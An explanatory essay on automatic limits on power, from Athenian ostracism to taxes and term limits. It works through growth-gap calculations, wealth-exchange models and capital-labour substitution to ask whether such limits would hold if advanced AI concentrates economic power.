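# Automatic limits on power and whether they survive transformative AI

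## What an automatic limit on power is and what AI changes

An automatic limit on power is a rule or process that slows, removes or disperses power once a set condition holds, without a fresh political decision. Presidential term limits are the best-known example, and others include merger thresholds in competition law, progressive taxes, inheritance rules and sunset clauses, which end a law on a preset date. Legislators wrote these rules for societies in which anyone who wanted to rule a country or run a large company needed many other people to work, fight and keep accounts for them. Advanced AI may reduce that need, and a rule that has restrained presidents or industrialists for a century could then stop working without anyone repealing it.

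### The parts of an automatic limit

Ancient Athens had an early version. After the Athenians threw out the family of the tyrant Peisistratus in 510 BC, the reformer Cleisthenes proposed ostracism, a yearly opportunity to send one man away. The assembly first voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, the citizens came back about two months later to a fenced-off part of the public square, and each handed in a potsherd (an *ostrakon*) with a man's name on it. The historian Philochorus describes the count and the exile in a fragment that California State University, Northridge publishes in translation. The chief magistrates and the council counted the sherds. If the man with the most had at least 6,000, he had ten days to settle his affairs and then had to stay away for ten years, though he kept the income from his property. Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides*, instead gives 6,000 as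 the minimum for all the votes together.

The procedure has the four parts that every automatic limit needs: a measured quantity (the number of sherds); a trigger, meaning the measured condition that activates the limit (6,000 sherds); a response (ten years' absence); and an enforcer (the archons and the council, backed by the citizen body). Modern rules have the same four parts.

| Limit | Measured quantity | Trigger | Response | Enforcer |
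|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostracism | Sherds with a man's name | 6,000 | Ten years outside Athens | Archons, council, citizens |
| US presidential term limit | Presidential elections won | Two | No third election | Election officials and courts |
| Merger threshold | Size of the deal or of the companies | A sum in the statute | Notification and a waiting period | Competition authority |
| Progressive income tax | Yearly income | The start of each tax band | A higher rate above that point | Tax authority |
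| Inheritance tax | Value of the estate | The owner's death | Tax on the part above an allowance | Tax authority and courts |
| Sunset clause | Time | The expiry date | The law lapses | Officials and courts, who stop applying it |

Ostracism is a borderline case of an automatic limit, because the Athenians still had to vote twice. But the question came up every year by rule, and the number of votes needed and the penalty were fixed in advance. Nobody had to bring a charge or prove one.

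A discretionary check, by contrast, requires someone to choose to act against a powerful person when that person is most able to offer rewards or make threats. Legislators must choose to impeach a president and then to convict, and a prosecutor must choose to bring a case. With an automatic limit, people make the hard choice earlier, before anyone knows whom the rule will affect. The difference is one of degree. In *Pruning of the People*, a study of ostracism, Emily Salamanca (2023) notes that theorists of "militant democracy", who want democracies to restrain their own enemies, see ostracism as a forerunner of impeachment. Even the most mechanical rule also needs people to enforce it. A term limit does not remove a president who refuses to leave if the courts, the police and the army all fail to act.

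### Four forms of power

The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and traces it to four sources. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Churches have it, as do movements such as nationalism and socialism. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. G. William Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, draws on Mann's earlier work to describe the other two. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power is a state's regulation of a territory.

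Domhoff argues for treating military power as separate from the state, though many theorists treat it as part of the state. One reason is that most states in history did not control all the armed forces on their territory. Another is that an army that officially obeys the state can still overthrow the state's leaders. The four sources are ideal types, as Mann (2012) explains in *Globalizations*, and real institutions mix them.

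One form of power can turn into another, and Domhoff compares this to energy in physics, which has no primary form. In his account of medieval Europe, merchants who traded over longer distances from the twelfth century onward needed protection from bandits and petty rulers, so they lent money to kings (economic power). The kings used it to raise larger armies (military power), which extended the territory they could regulate (political power). Their wars also opened new markets to the merchants who had paid for them (economic power again). The process could also start with military power. Between 1302 and 1315, spear-armed infantry in close formation beat mounted nobles in a series of battles, and the nobility then had to turn to the state for standing armies to protect its land.

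Conversion is the main difficulty in designing a limit. A rule that caps one form of power leaves its holder free to build up another and convert it later. Ostracism removed a man from Athenian politics but let him keep his fortune. A term limit ends a presidency, but the former president may still control a party or a television network, or have the loyalty of the generals.

Some power is also hard to see. Mann separates authoritative power, which works through commands that people consciously obey, from diffused power, which spreads without commands. His standard example of diffused power is a market, whose constraints people tend to experience as natural. An official can easily count terms in office, but it is much harder to measure how far a whole economy has come to depend on one supplier.

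AI is not a fifth source of power in Mann's scheme. Mann argues that science greatly increases what human groups can do together but gives scientists little power over others, because they work for people who hold the other four kinds. This applies only partly to AI, because a company that runs an AI system on its own computers can decide who uses it, at what price and for what, whereas a physicist loses control of a result after publishing it.

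### Two changes that AI may bring

Transformative AI means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work. It could disturb existing limits in two ways.

One is labour substitution. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration* by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A leader has to pay these people and persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, and they can refuse. If AI systems do the work, the leader needs fewer people, and the systems' owners collect income that once went to wages.

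The usual measure of the second effect is the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. In the United States it fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *A new low for American workers* (Rebecca Crosby, 2026) gives the share in early 2000 as 63.9% and notes that the record goes back to 1947. Crosby calls the figure a share of GDP, but the series covers only nonfarm business, as Phillips (2026) labels it in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

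AI probably explains little of this fall so far. The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960, and Phillips shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came before companies sold language models. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly dates the recent gains in American productivity to before AI. Businesses also still pay more for labour than for capital, so labour substitution has some way to go before workers stop mattering to employers.

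The other change is a fast-growing lead in AI research. If AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement speeds up the next, and whoever gets there first may pull far ahead. Suppose the capability of the best systems doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has about 70% of the leader's capability. If the doubling time shrinks to three months, a rival still six months behind has only 25%. Such a lead could produce a dominant AI actor, meaning a company, state or small group whose control of AI gives it far more power than its rivals.

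The inputs to AI research are already concentrated in a few companies. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration is heavy but falls short of a single lead, since Nvidia sells to competing developers and the three owners of computing capacity compete with one another. Power is more dispersed in the wider economy, where 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. But it also notes that AI companies already use some models without releasing them, so outsiders may misjudge how far ahead the leader is.

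People disagree about how far either change will go. 80,000 Hours ranks the concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems, but lists several reasons it might not happen. Self-reinforcing research might stall and let those behind catch up, or competition might keep strong models available to everyone. Forecasts have also varied widely with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey that the organisation cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but they gave the automation of all human occupations the same chance only by 2116. Those answers predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and 2047 now looks like a cautious estimate.

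### Five questions for any limit

Whether a given limit would survive these changes depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the rule measure the kind of power that matters?
2. Is its drag large enough?
3. Is its enforcement lag short enough?
4. Who enforces it, and do they still have leverage?
5. Can the limited party repeal or evade it?

Ostracism allowed an unusually broad measure of power. Aristotle, in a passage that Salamanca quotes, describes its targets as men who predominated through wealth, the number of their friends or any other political influence, and each voter could weigh all of these at once. Modern rules rely instead on a number that an official can check, but this narrower measure can miss the power it is meant to capture. For example, a company that keeps its best AI system for its own use may have a small share of every market that a regulator examines.

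Drag is the number of percentage points a year that a limit takes off the leading actor's growth. It should be compared with the growth gap, which is how much faster that actor grows than everyone else combined. If a company outgrows the rest of the economy by ten points a year and a tax takes four points off its growth, its share still rises, but more slowly. Ostracism was drastic for the man removed, but it could remove only one man a year, and Salamanca counts just nine confirmed cases in about seventy years. It gave little protection against groups, such as the oligarchs who seized Athens in 411 and 404 BC.

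The enforcement lag is the time between when a trigger is met and when the limit takes effect. An Athenian who became too powerful just after the yearly vote was safe for more than a year. That did little harm in a city where influence took decades to build, but a year is a long time when an actor's capabilities double every few months. Stead and Hobbs divide extreme concentration of power through AI into three steps: an actor acquires power, uses it to disempower most people, and then embeds the new order so firmly that nobody can contest it. A limit has to work before the third step is complete, because no limit helps after that.

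The Athenian enforcers had leverage because thousands of citizens had just shown up to vote and the city could not defend itself without them. A ruler with loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials might not have to care what such people want. Enforcers must also be willing to act. Salamanca argues that scholars since Aristotle have focused too narrowly on the expulsion, and that the months of debate and the mass vote also taught Athenians to think of the democracy as theirs. If she is right, few people may feel moved to defend a rule that operates largely unnoticed, a weakness ostracism did not have.

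The end of ostracism answers the fifth question. Around 417 BC the Athenians were about to banish either Alcibiades or Nicias, the two most powerful men in the city and bitter opponents. According to Plutarch, the two agreed to combine their factions and turn the vote against a lesser politician, Hyperbolus. The citizens were so disgusted that they gave up the procedure. The two men only had to cooperate once, without repealing anything, because the rule had no safeguard against targets who acted together.

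Limits also do harm, because a rule that stops a would-be tyrant can block an able leader or an organisation whose size is useful to everyone. The Athenians banished Aristides, a statesman known as "the Just", and Plutarch tells of a voter who wanted him gone merely because he was tired of hearing that name. The Athenians recalled Aristides and the other exiles within a few years, according to the texts at CSUN.

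## How to calculate whether a limit holds

Calculating whether a limit's drag is large enough and its enforcement lag short enough requires only the growth gap, the drag, and the leader's share of something measurable, such as world output or computing capacity.

### How fast a share grows

The easiest quantity to work with is the leader's odds, meaning its size divided by the combined size of everyone else:

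odds = share / (1 − share)

A leader with a 10% share has odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9, and a leader with 50% has odds of 1. If the leader grows by 8% a year and everyone else by 3%, the growth gap is 5 points and the odds grow by about 5% a year. The same would happen if the leader grew by 55% and everyone else by 50%, because only the gap matters.

Taking the natural logarithm turns this steady multiplication into steady addition. With a gap of 5 points, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.05 every year. Going from 10% to 50% raises the logarithm from −2.2 to 0, which takes 2.2/0.05, or about 44 years. With a gap of 50 points, it takes 4.4 years.

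| Growth gap (points a year) | Years from 10% to 25% | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 44 | 88 |
| 15 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 29 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

(The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 50% a year means growth of 65% over a calendar year.)

The leader's share follows an S-shaped curve. With a 5-point gap in annual growth rates, a leader with a 10% share gains less than half a percentage point in the next year, while a leader with 50% gains about 1.25 points. Extending the early years in a straight line will therefore underestimate the leader's later share.

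A gap of 5 points is large for whole economies, which have mostly grown by a few per cent a year. AI could make much larger gaps possible. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. If one actor grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, the gap would be about 23 points, and the actor's share would rise from 10% to 50% in a little over nine years.

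*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) also covers a more extreme case, in which a single company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's odds are therefore 1/400, and it needs between eight and nine doublings to draw level. If its capital doubled every month, that would take about nine months. If it doubled once a year and everyone else stood still, it would take nearly nine years, and the monopoly would probably have ended by then. Forethought originally estimated a doubling time of about a year once AI matches human abilities, but says in a later note on the page that faster doubling is more plausible, because the AI available by then might be far more capable.

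### Constant drag and rising resistance

Assume for now that whatever the limit takes from the leader is consumed and does not help rivals grow. The logarithm of the odds then rises each year by the gap minus the drag.

A constant drag therefore holds the leader's share only if it is at least as large as the gap. A smaller drag only slows the share's growth. With a gap of 10 points and no drag, a leader goes from 10% to 50% in 22 years. A drag of 4 points stretches this to 37 years, and a drag of 8 points to 110 years. A century may be long enough for many purposes, but the same 8-point drag would delay a leader with a 50-point gap by less than a year.

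Rising resistance works differently, because the drag can start small and still catch up with the gap. Take a drag equal to 0.2 times the share, so that a leader with 10% loses 2 points of growth a year and a leader with 50% loses 10. The leader's share stops rising where the drag equals the gap:

0.2 × share = gap

With a gap of 5 points, the leader stops at 25%, and with a gap of 15 points, at 75%. An actor that owned everything would lose only 20 points, so a leader with a gap of more than 20 points never stops.

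The limit slows the leader's growth long before its share stops rising. With a 5-point gap, the leader takes about 42 years to go from 10% to 20%, compared with 16 years if there were no limit.

With a gap of 50 points, the same rule achieves almost nothing. The leader reaches 50% after 4.9 years instead of 4.4. Holding such a leader at 25% would take a drag of twice the share, which is ten times as steep as the current one. A rule that worked well for decades could therefore fail because growth sped up, even if officials enforced it exactly as before.

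### When size itself brings an advantage

So far the gap has been constant, but large actors often have advantages that grow with their size. They can borrow more cheaply, gather more data or spread the cost of research over more customers. The gap then rises with the share, and the drag has to rise faster for the limit to hold.

If a leader's gap is 5 points plus 0.1 times its share, a drag of 0.2 times the share stops it at a share of 50%, where the gap and the drag are both 10 points. Without the added advantage from size, the drag would stop it at 25%. If the advantage from size is 0.15 times the share, the gap and the drag meet only at 100%, so the limit fails completely even though the drag still rises faster than the advantage.

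A limit holds only if drag rises faster with share than the leader's advantage (the gap) does, and catches up with it at a share that people can accept. Suppose a lucky year pushes the leader's share slightly above the point where drag and the gap are equal. If drag rises faster with share, it now exceeds the gap and the share falls back. If the gap rises faster, the leader pulls further ahead and the gap is larger still the next year.

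A constant drag fails this test whenever size brings an advantage, though it can appear to work for a long time. Suppose the drag is 10 points and the gap is 5 points plus 0.2 times the leader's share. Below a 25% share, the drag is larger than the gap, so the leader shrinks. Above 25%, the gap is larger and grows every year. The limit's good record against small leaders would therefore be misleading, because it does little about a large one.

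Forethought describes a version of this for national economies. Today a country cannot quickly turn output into more workers. If AI and robots did the work, it could spend its output on more of them, which would raise output further. In the simplest model, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the largest economy would outgrow the others if they were all isolated. But if the others traded freely with one another, they would grow like a single large economy, and the leader would pull ahead only if it produced more than half of world output.

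The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and suggests that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. Eight times a quarter is more than 100%, so the multiplication has to be applied to the odds, meaning the US share divided by everyone else's. The odds rise from 1/3 to 8/3, which is a share of 73%. Forethought doubts that a country could easily hold such a lead, because others can copy its technology.

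In this model, the gap also widens as the world economy grows, even if the leader's share stays the same. A limit with a fixed schedule of drag would eventually fall behind, so any brackets for AI actors would need to account for how fast those actors are growing.

### The cost of delay

During the enforcement lag, the leader keeps outgrowing the rest by the full gap, so the logarithm of its odds rises by the gap multiplied by the lag. Over a five-year lag, a 5-point gap adds 0.25, which takes a leader from 10% to about 12.5%, while a 50-point gap adds 2.5 and takes it to about 57%.

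| Growth gap (points a year) | Share after a 1-year lag | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 11.4% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 23.2% | 57.5% |
| 100 | 23.2% | 45.1% | 94.3% |

(Each leader starts at 10% when it meets the trigger.)

It is not unusual for a major competition case to take five years. In a slow-moving industry this delay does little harm, but when the gap is ten times larger, the delay has to be ten times shorter to give the same protection.

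The alternative is a lower trigger. If enforcement takes five years and the aim is to act before a leader with a 50-point gap passes 25%, the trigger would have to be a share of about 2.7%. That would catch many organisations that were never going to dominate anything, and enforcers would have to deal with all of them.

The effects of late enforcement are also hard to reverse. A leader that has reached a 57% share with a 50-point gap needs a drag of 50 points just to stay there. A drag of 60 points would reduce its share, but at a net rate of only 10 points a year, so undoing five years of delay would take 25 years. A limit already in force can also lag if it relies on old figures. A leader at 25% with a 50-point gap had only about 17% a year earlier, so a rule based on last year's share would apply too little drag.

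### The physicists' model of wealth

These calculations assume the growth gap. In a family of models from statistical physics, wealth concentration instead results from many small trades between individuals. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) studies the best-known of these, the yard-sale model, and identifies the point at which redistribution no longer prevents one person from holding a substantial part of all wealth.

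In the basic model, a fixed number of people share a fixed amount of wealth. Two of them meet at random and trade. People misjudge prices, so one of them usually gains at the other's expense. The gain is set at a small fraction of the poorer person's wealth, and a fair coin flip determines who receives it.

Although every toss is fair, one person eventually owns everything. Someone with 100 might always trade with richer people and stake 20% of her wealth each time. If she wins and then loses, she goes from 100 to 120 to 96. If she loses and then wins, she goes from 100 to 80 to 96. Either way, she has lost 4 to the people she traded with. Rich people stake a much smaller share of their wealth, so they can survive longer runs of bad luck. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) adds that the stakes shrink as the poorer person's wealth approaches zero, which makes it hard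 to recover.

Boghosian and colleagues then add two parameters:

- Redistribution, written τ (tau), is a flat tax on everyone's wealth. The model divides the proceeds equally among the whole population.
- Wealth-attained advantage, written ζ (zeta), biases the coin towards the richer trader, in proportion to the difference in wealth. It represents things like better investment returns and cheaper loans.

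If redistribution (τ) is at least as strong as the advantage (ζ), nobody holds more than a negligible fraction of the total in a large population. If the advantage is stronger, one holder ends up with a share of 1 − τ/ζ, which is 20% when the advantage is a quarter stronger than redistribution and 50% when it is twice as strong. Simulations with 64 to 512 people give shares close to this formula, and the larger simulations are the closest.

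The form of the advantage matters as well as its strength. In an earlier version (2007) by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer trader has the same extra chance of winning however small the difference in wealth. Past the critical point, that model jumps straight to one person owning everything. With the smoother bias, the top share grows gradually from zero, so a slight shortfall in redistribution produces an oligarch with only a small share of the wealth.

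The model also connects directly to the share formula. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, show that the top holder's share *c* changes at the rate

*c* × [ζ(1 − *c*) − τ]

Without the tax, this is the path of a leader with a constant growth gap of ζ. With the tax, the logarithm of the odds rises each year by ζ − τ/(1 − *c*). The second term is the drag. It increases with the leader's share even though the tax rate is flat, because the proceeds go to everyone else, so the tax makes the rivals larger as well as the leader smaller.

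The effect of a tax therefore depends heavily on how the money is used. If the leader has an advantage of 5 points and pays a tax of 4, its share stops growing at 20% when the proceeds go to the others. If the state consumes the proceeds, the leader's share keeps growing, only more slowly. Even with redistribution, a weak limit is not enough against a very large advantage. With an advantage of 50 points, the same 4-point tax stops the leader's share from growing only at 92%.

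*ODE models of wealth concentration and taxation* (Boghosian and Börgers, 2023) uses this equation to compare several kinds of tax. A progressive wealth tax has the same critical point as a flat tax set at its starting rate, but it leaves the oligarch with less. In the example with a 5-point advantage, suppose the tax starts at 4% and rises steadily with wealth, reaching 8% for someone with a fifth of all wealth. The oligarch would then end up with 4% of all wealth, compared with 20% under a flat 4% tax.

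In the model, a tax on gains alone does not stop wealth from concentrating. If the state takes half of every gain, the oligarch's advantage halves and each step takes twice as long, but the oligarch's share of wealth still approaches 100%. The model treats all income as wealth won from others, so the result is better evidence about the logic of such a tax than about any country's tax code.

Boghosian and Börgers also let the advantage increase with the oligarch's share of all wealth, which creates a tipping point. If the tax rate is 16% of the advantage parameter, the oligarch's share shrinks to nothing when it starts below 20% and grows to 80% when it starts above 20%. If the tax rate exceeds a quarter of the parameter, no oligarch can last. A tax that could have prevented an oligarchy may therefore be too weak to remove one that already exists.

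### How well the model fits

Li, Boghosian and Li (2016), in *The Affine Wealth Model*, tested the approach on ten American household surveys from 1989 to 2016. They added the 400 richest Americans, whom the surveys leave out, from the *Forbes* list. They also added a third parameter to allow for debt, since about 11% of the population owed more than it owned in 2016. For each survey, they chose the parameters that best reproduced the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of all wealth held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on.

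The average error of the fit was about 0.15%. In all ten surveys, the best fit was on the oligarchic side of the critical point, and the model assigned between 22% and 32% of the country's wealth to the oligarchy. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) fits the same model to fourteen European countries and finds all of them near the critical point.

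A close fit to the curve supports the mechanism less than it seems to, since three adjustable parameters can reproduce many smooth curves. The oligarchy's estimated share of all wealth also depends heavily on the version of the model. For 2013, it is 8.33% in the version without debt and 29.58% in the version with debt. Neither figure corresponds to an identifiable group. Boghosian and Börgers cite an estimate that the 400 wealthiest Americans held 3.5% of the country's wealth in 2020.

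The fits also assume that the distribution of wealth has settled. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016) dispute this in *Far from equilibrium*. In their model, each person's wealth grows at a partly random rate, and a reallocation rate moves wealth from rich to poor when it is positive and from poor to rich when it is negative. They estimated the reallocation rate for each year from American wealth shares between 1917 and 2012, without assuming that the distribution ever settles. The rate was mostly positive until the 1980s and negative from the middle of that decade. When it is negative, inequality in the model grows without limit. Even at the highest rate they found, 2% a year, the distribution would have taken about 50 years to settle.

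This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a fitted parameter to estimate how far a country is from oligarchy. It also affects the design of limits. If the final share is decades away, its exact value matters less than how far the leader gets in the first few years, especially when AI might change the growth gap again before the share is reached.

### What the calculations leave out

The basic yard-sale model has no production. In 2006 the economists Gallegati, Keen, Lux and Ormerod objected that income in industrial economies comes from production, so a model with only exchange cannot describe it realistically. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) quotes and endorses their criticism. The physicist McCauley, in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, replied that he had long made many of the same points, though he disagreed with part of their remedy. *Kinetic models of immediate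 exchange* (2015) argues that exchange-only models can be read as economies in which everyone produces and consumes at the same rate. That defence is of little use for working out what happens if one actor produces much more than the rest.

Later versions include growth. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes one from 2021 in which total wealth grows each year and each person's share of the new wealth is proportional to their existing wealth raised to some exponent. If the exponent is one half, someone a hundred times richer than a neighbour receives ten times as much of the new wealth, and the distribution stays stable. If the exponent is one or more, wealth concentrates as before. Growth therefore prevents concentration only when the poor receive a larger share of new wealth than they hold of existing wealth. That could be difficult to arrange if AI does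 most of the work and its owners collect the income.

The basic model also lets anyone trade with anyone. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites work by Börgers and Greengard on people who trade only with their neighbours in a network. In many such networks, several people who are not neighbours become rich, and no single person ends up with all the wealth. A company that sells AI services to the whole world is closer to the basic model, though export controls could divide its market.

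These models also leave out new rivals. No one joins the yard-sale economy, and in the share formula an actor that starts with no share never gains any. But new companies sometimes overtake old ones within a decade. When that happens, a forecast based only on today's competitors will overstate the gap, and a limit may look weaker than it is.

Lobbying can make a limit weaker than it looks, because the calculations treat the tax rate as fixed. Boghosian and colleagues note that real oligarchs lobby hard against taxes. This makes sense in their model, where the oligarch's final share depends only on the ratio of tax to advantage. Boghosian and Börgers consider an oligarch who cuts the tax rate in proportion to their own share, so that someone with 30% of all wealth pays 30% less than the full rate. This lobbying exactly cancels the rise in resistance that redistribution created, leaving a constant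 drag. If the full rate is below the advantage, the oligarch eventually takes all the wealth instead of stopping at a partial share.

The share formula works only for quantities with a known total. A regulator could apply it separately to wealth, computing capacity and armed drones, but not to the loyalty of officials, which has no agreed unit.

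## Limits that no law created

Powerful actors also face resistance that no legislature designed. Owners of capital have had to compete for workers, and large organisations have wasted effort on managing themselves. Rivals have copied inventions, and threatened states have formed alliances. This resistance tends to increase as an actor grows, even without an official to measure anything. Although nobody can repeal these limits, a new technology can remove them without a vote.

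### Scarce labour

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating unless a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy redistribution interrupts this, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In their account, past fortunes were limited because capital needs workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each one earns less and wages rise.

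They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one owner gains by digging another oasis, but if they all dig, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and the owners together earn less.

How fast the return on capital falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists often describe the whole economy with a production function in which this number is constant:

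Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and *a* is the weight of capital in production. If firms pay for each input according to what one more unit of it would add to output, then

capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with a third of national income, so this ratio is 1/2, and the capital stock then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 1/20 and capital's share drops to about 5%. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 1/2, the ratio rises to about 1.6 and capital's share reaches about 61%.

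| Elasticity | Output | Total wages | Total capital income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.2 | 5% |
| 1 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | 33% |
| 2 | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 5.4 | 61% |

(Effect of ten times as much capital with the same number of workers.)

Below an elasticity of 1, capital and labour are complements, and owners who accumulate ten times as much capital end up with a fifth of their former income. Above 1, they are substitutes, and accumulation raises the owners' income. Wages still rise by about 70% in the last row, so workers can become richer while their share of income shrinks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates the effects on wages and labour share in a model with both AI and ordinary capital. More AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers wages only above about 3.

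For a study of power, the more useful number is the share of output that would remain if everyone stopped working. With any elasticity below 1, the function puts this share at zero, however much capital there is. With an elasticity of 2, the share is 11% at the starting point, 38% after capital has grown tenfold and 69% after it has grown a hundredfold. These figures are only illustrative, because no data cover an economy without workers, but they show how a general strike could lose its force while pay was still rising.

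Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots eventually to push the elasticity above 1, because machines that can do every job remain useful as they multiply. Capital's share would then rise towards 100%. They expect that if some important goods still required people, spending would shift towards those goods and the labour share could even increase. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* sets out conditions under which capital's share stays well below 100% even with nearly complete automation, because growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

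### What the estimates of substitution show

Most of the evidence puts the elasticity below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and finds a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Havranek, Gechert and colleagues) collects 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 after correcting for three problems, including the tendency of journals to favour certain results. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites one prominent study that finds a value above 1 and another that finds one below, and attributes much of the spread to differences in method.

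Trammell and Patel add indirect evidence that labour is the bottleneck. Capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for centuries while the capital stock grew enormously. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the bottleneck. For example, in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

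All of this describes machines that already exist, but Trammell and Patel claim that the elasticity will change. *AI and jobs* points out that even recent aggregate figures mix so many kinds of capital that they reveal little about AI in particular. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) therefore measures AI capital separately, using data on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Adjusted for quality, the American stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The paper estimates an elasticity of 0.89 between AI and a combination of skilled labour and equipment, which makes the two complements.

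But 0.89 is close to the dividing line. If AI capital grew tenfold relative to skilled labour and equipment, its income relative to theirs would fall by only about a quarter. AI also had a weight of only 2.4% in production, and the series for AI capital ends in 2024, before companies began to give AI agents long tasks to do alone. The estimate is good evidence that AI had not broken the labour check by 2024, but weak evidence about the years since.

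But newer figures show workers' share of income falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the narrower measure for nonfarm businesses was 1.6% lower in that quarter than a year earlier.

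A falling labour share does not prove that the elasticity has passed 1. When a machine takes over a task that people used to do, the weight of capital (*a* in the formula) goes up, and labour's share can fall even if the remaining tasks need workers as much as ever. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, trace what this does to fortunes. In their model, households build up wealth until a random disaster wipes it out, and the return on wealth exceeds the rate at which people discount the future by

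chance of ruin × reluctance to shift consumption over time × capital's share of income

If the yearly chance of ruin is 4% and the reluctance is 2, raising capital's share from 20% to 40% doubles this premium from 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Existing fortunes then grow faster, which widens the growth gap between their owners and everyone else.

Moll and colleagues used an extended version of the model to simulate the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, and it reproduced about 75% of the measured rise in inequality at the top. But they chose the amount of automation to match the whole fall in the labour share, so the 75% figure is too high if something else caused part of that fall. Even so, the mechanism means that scarce labour can lose some of its restraining effect well before machines can replace everyone.

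### Two replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute machines for people and raise capital's share of income, but he objects to the inference that this share will reach 100%. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task, capital would have to grow without end for that to happen. Savers will keep adding capital only while its return covers both depreciation and the 3–5% a year they want for waiting.

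An elasticity of 2 does not guarantee this. In the example above, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, though never below a third of its starting level. Suppose it starts at 15% a year and savers need 10% to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. Capital would then quadruple and stop growing, with capital's share at 50%. For growth to continue forever, the lowest possible return would have to be above 10%, so technology must also make each machine more productive.

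Albrecht adds that fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% for waiting, the hardware has to earn 33% a year, however much of it already exists. The 30% figure is plausible, since in Luduvice and Pinheiro's data the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by about 27% a year between 2013 and 2024. But the same fall makes new capacity cheaper. Albrecht accepts that cheaper investment lowers the return savers need, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

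His objection is a strong argument against the prediction that workers will end up with nothing. It is weaker evidence that scarce labour will continue to restrain owners. He thinks capital's share could plausibly settle at 60% or 70%, and owners in such an economy would depend far less on workers than they do now.

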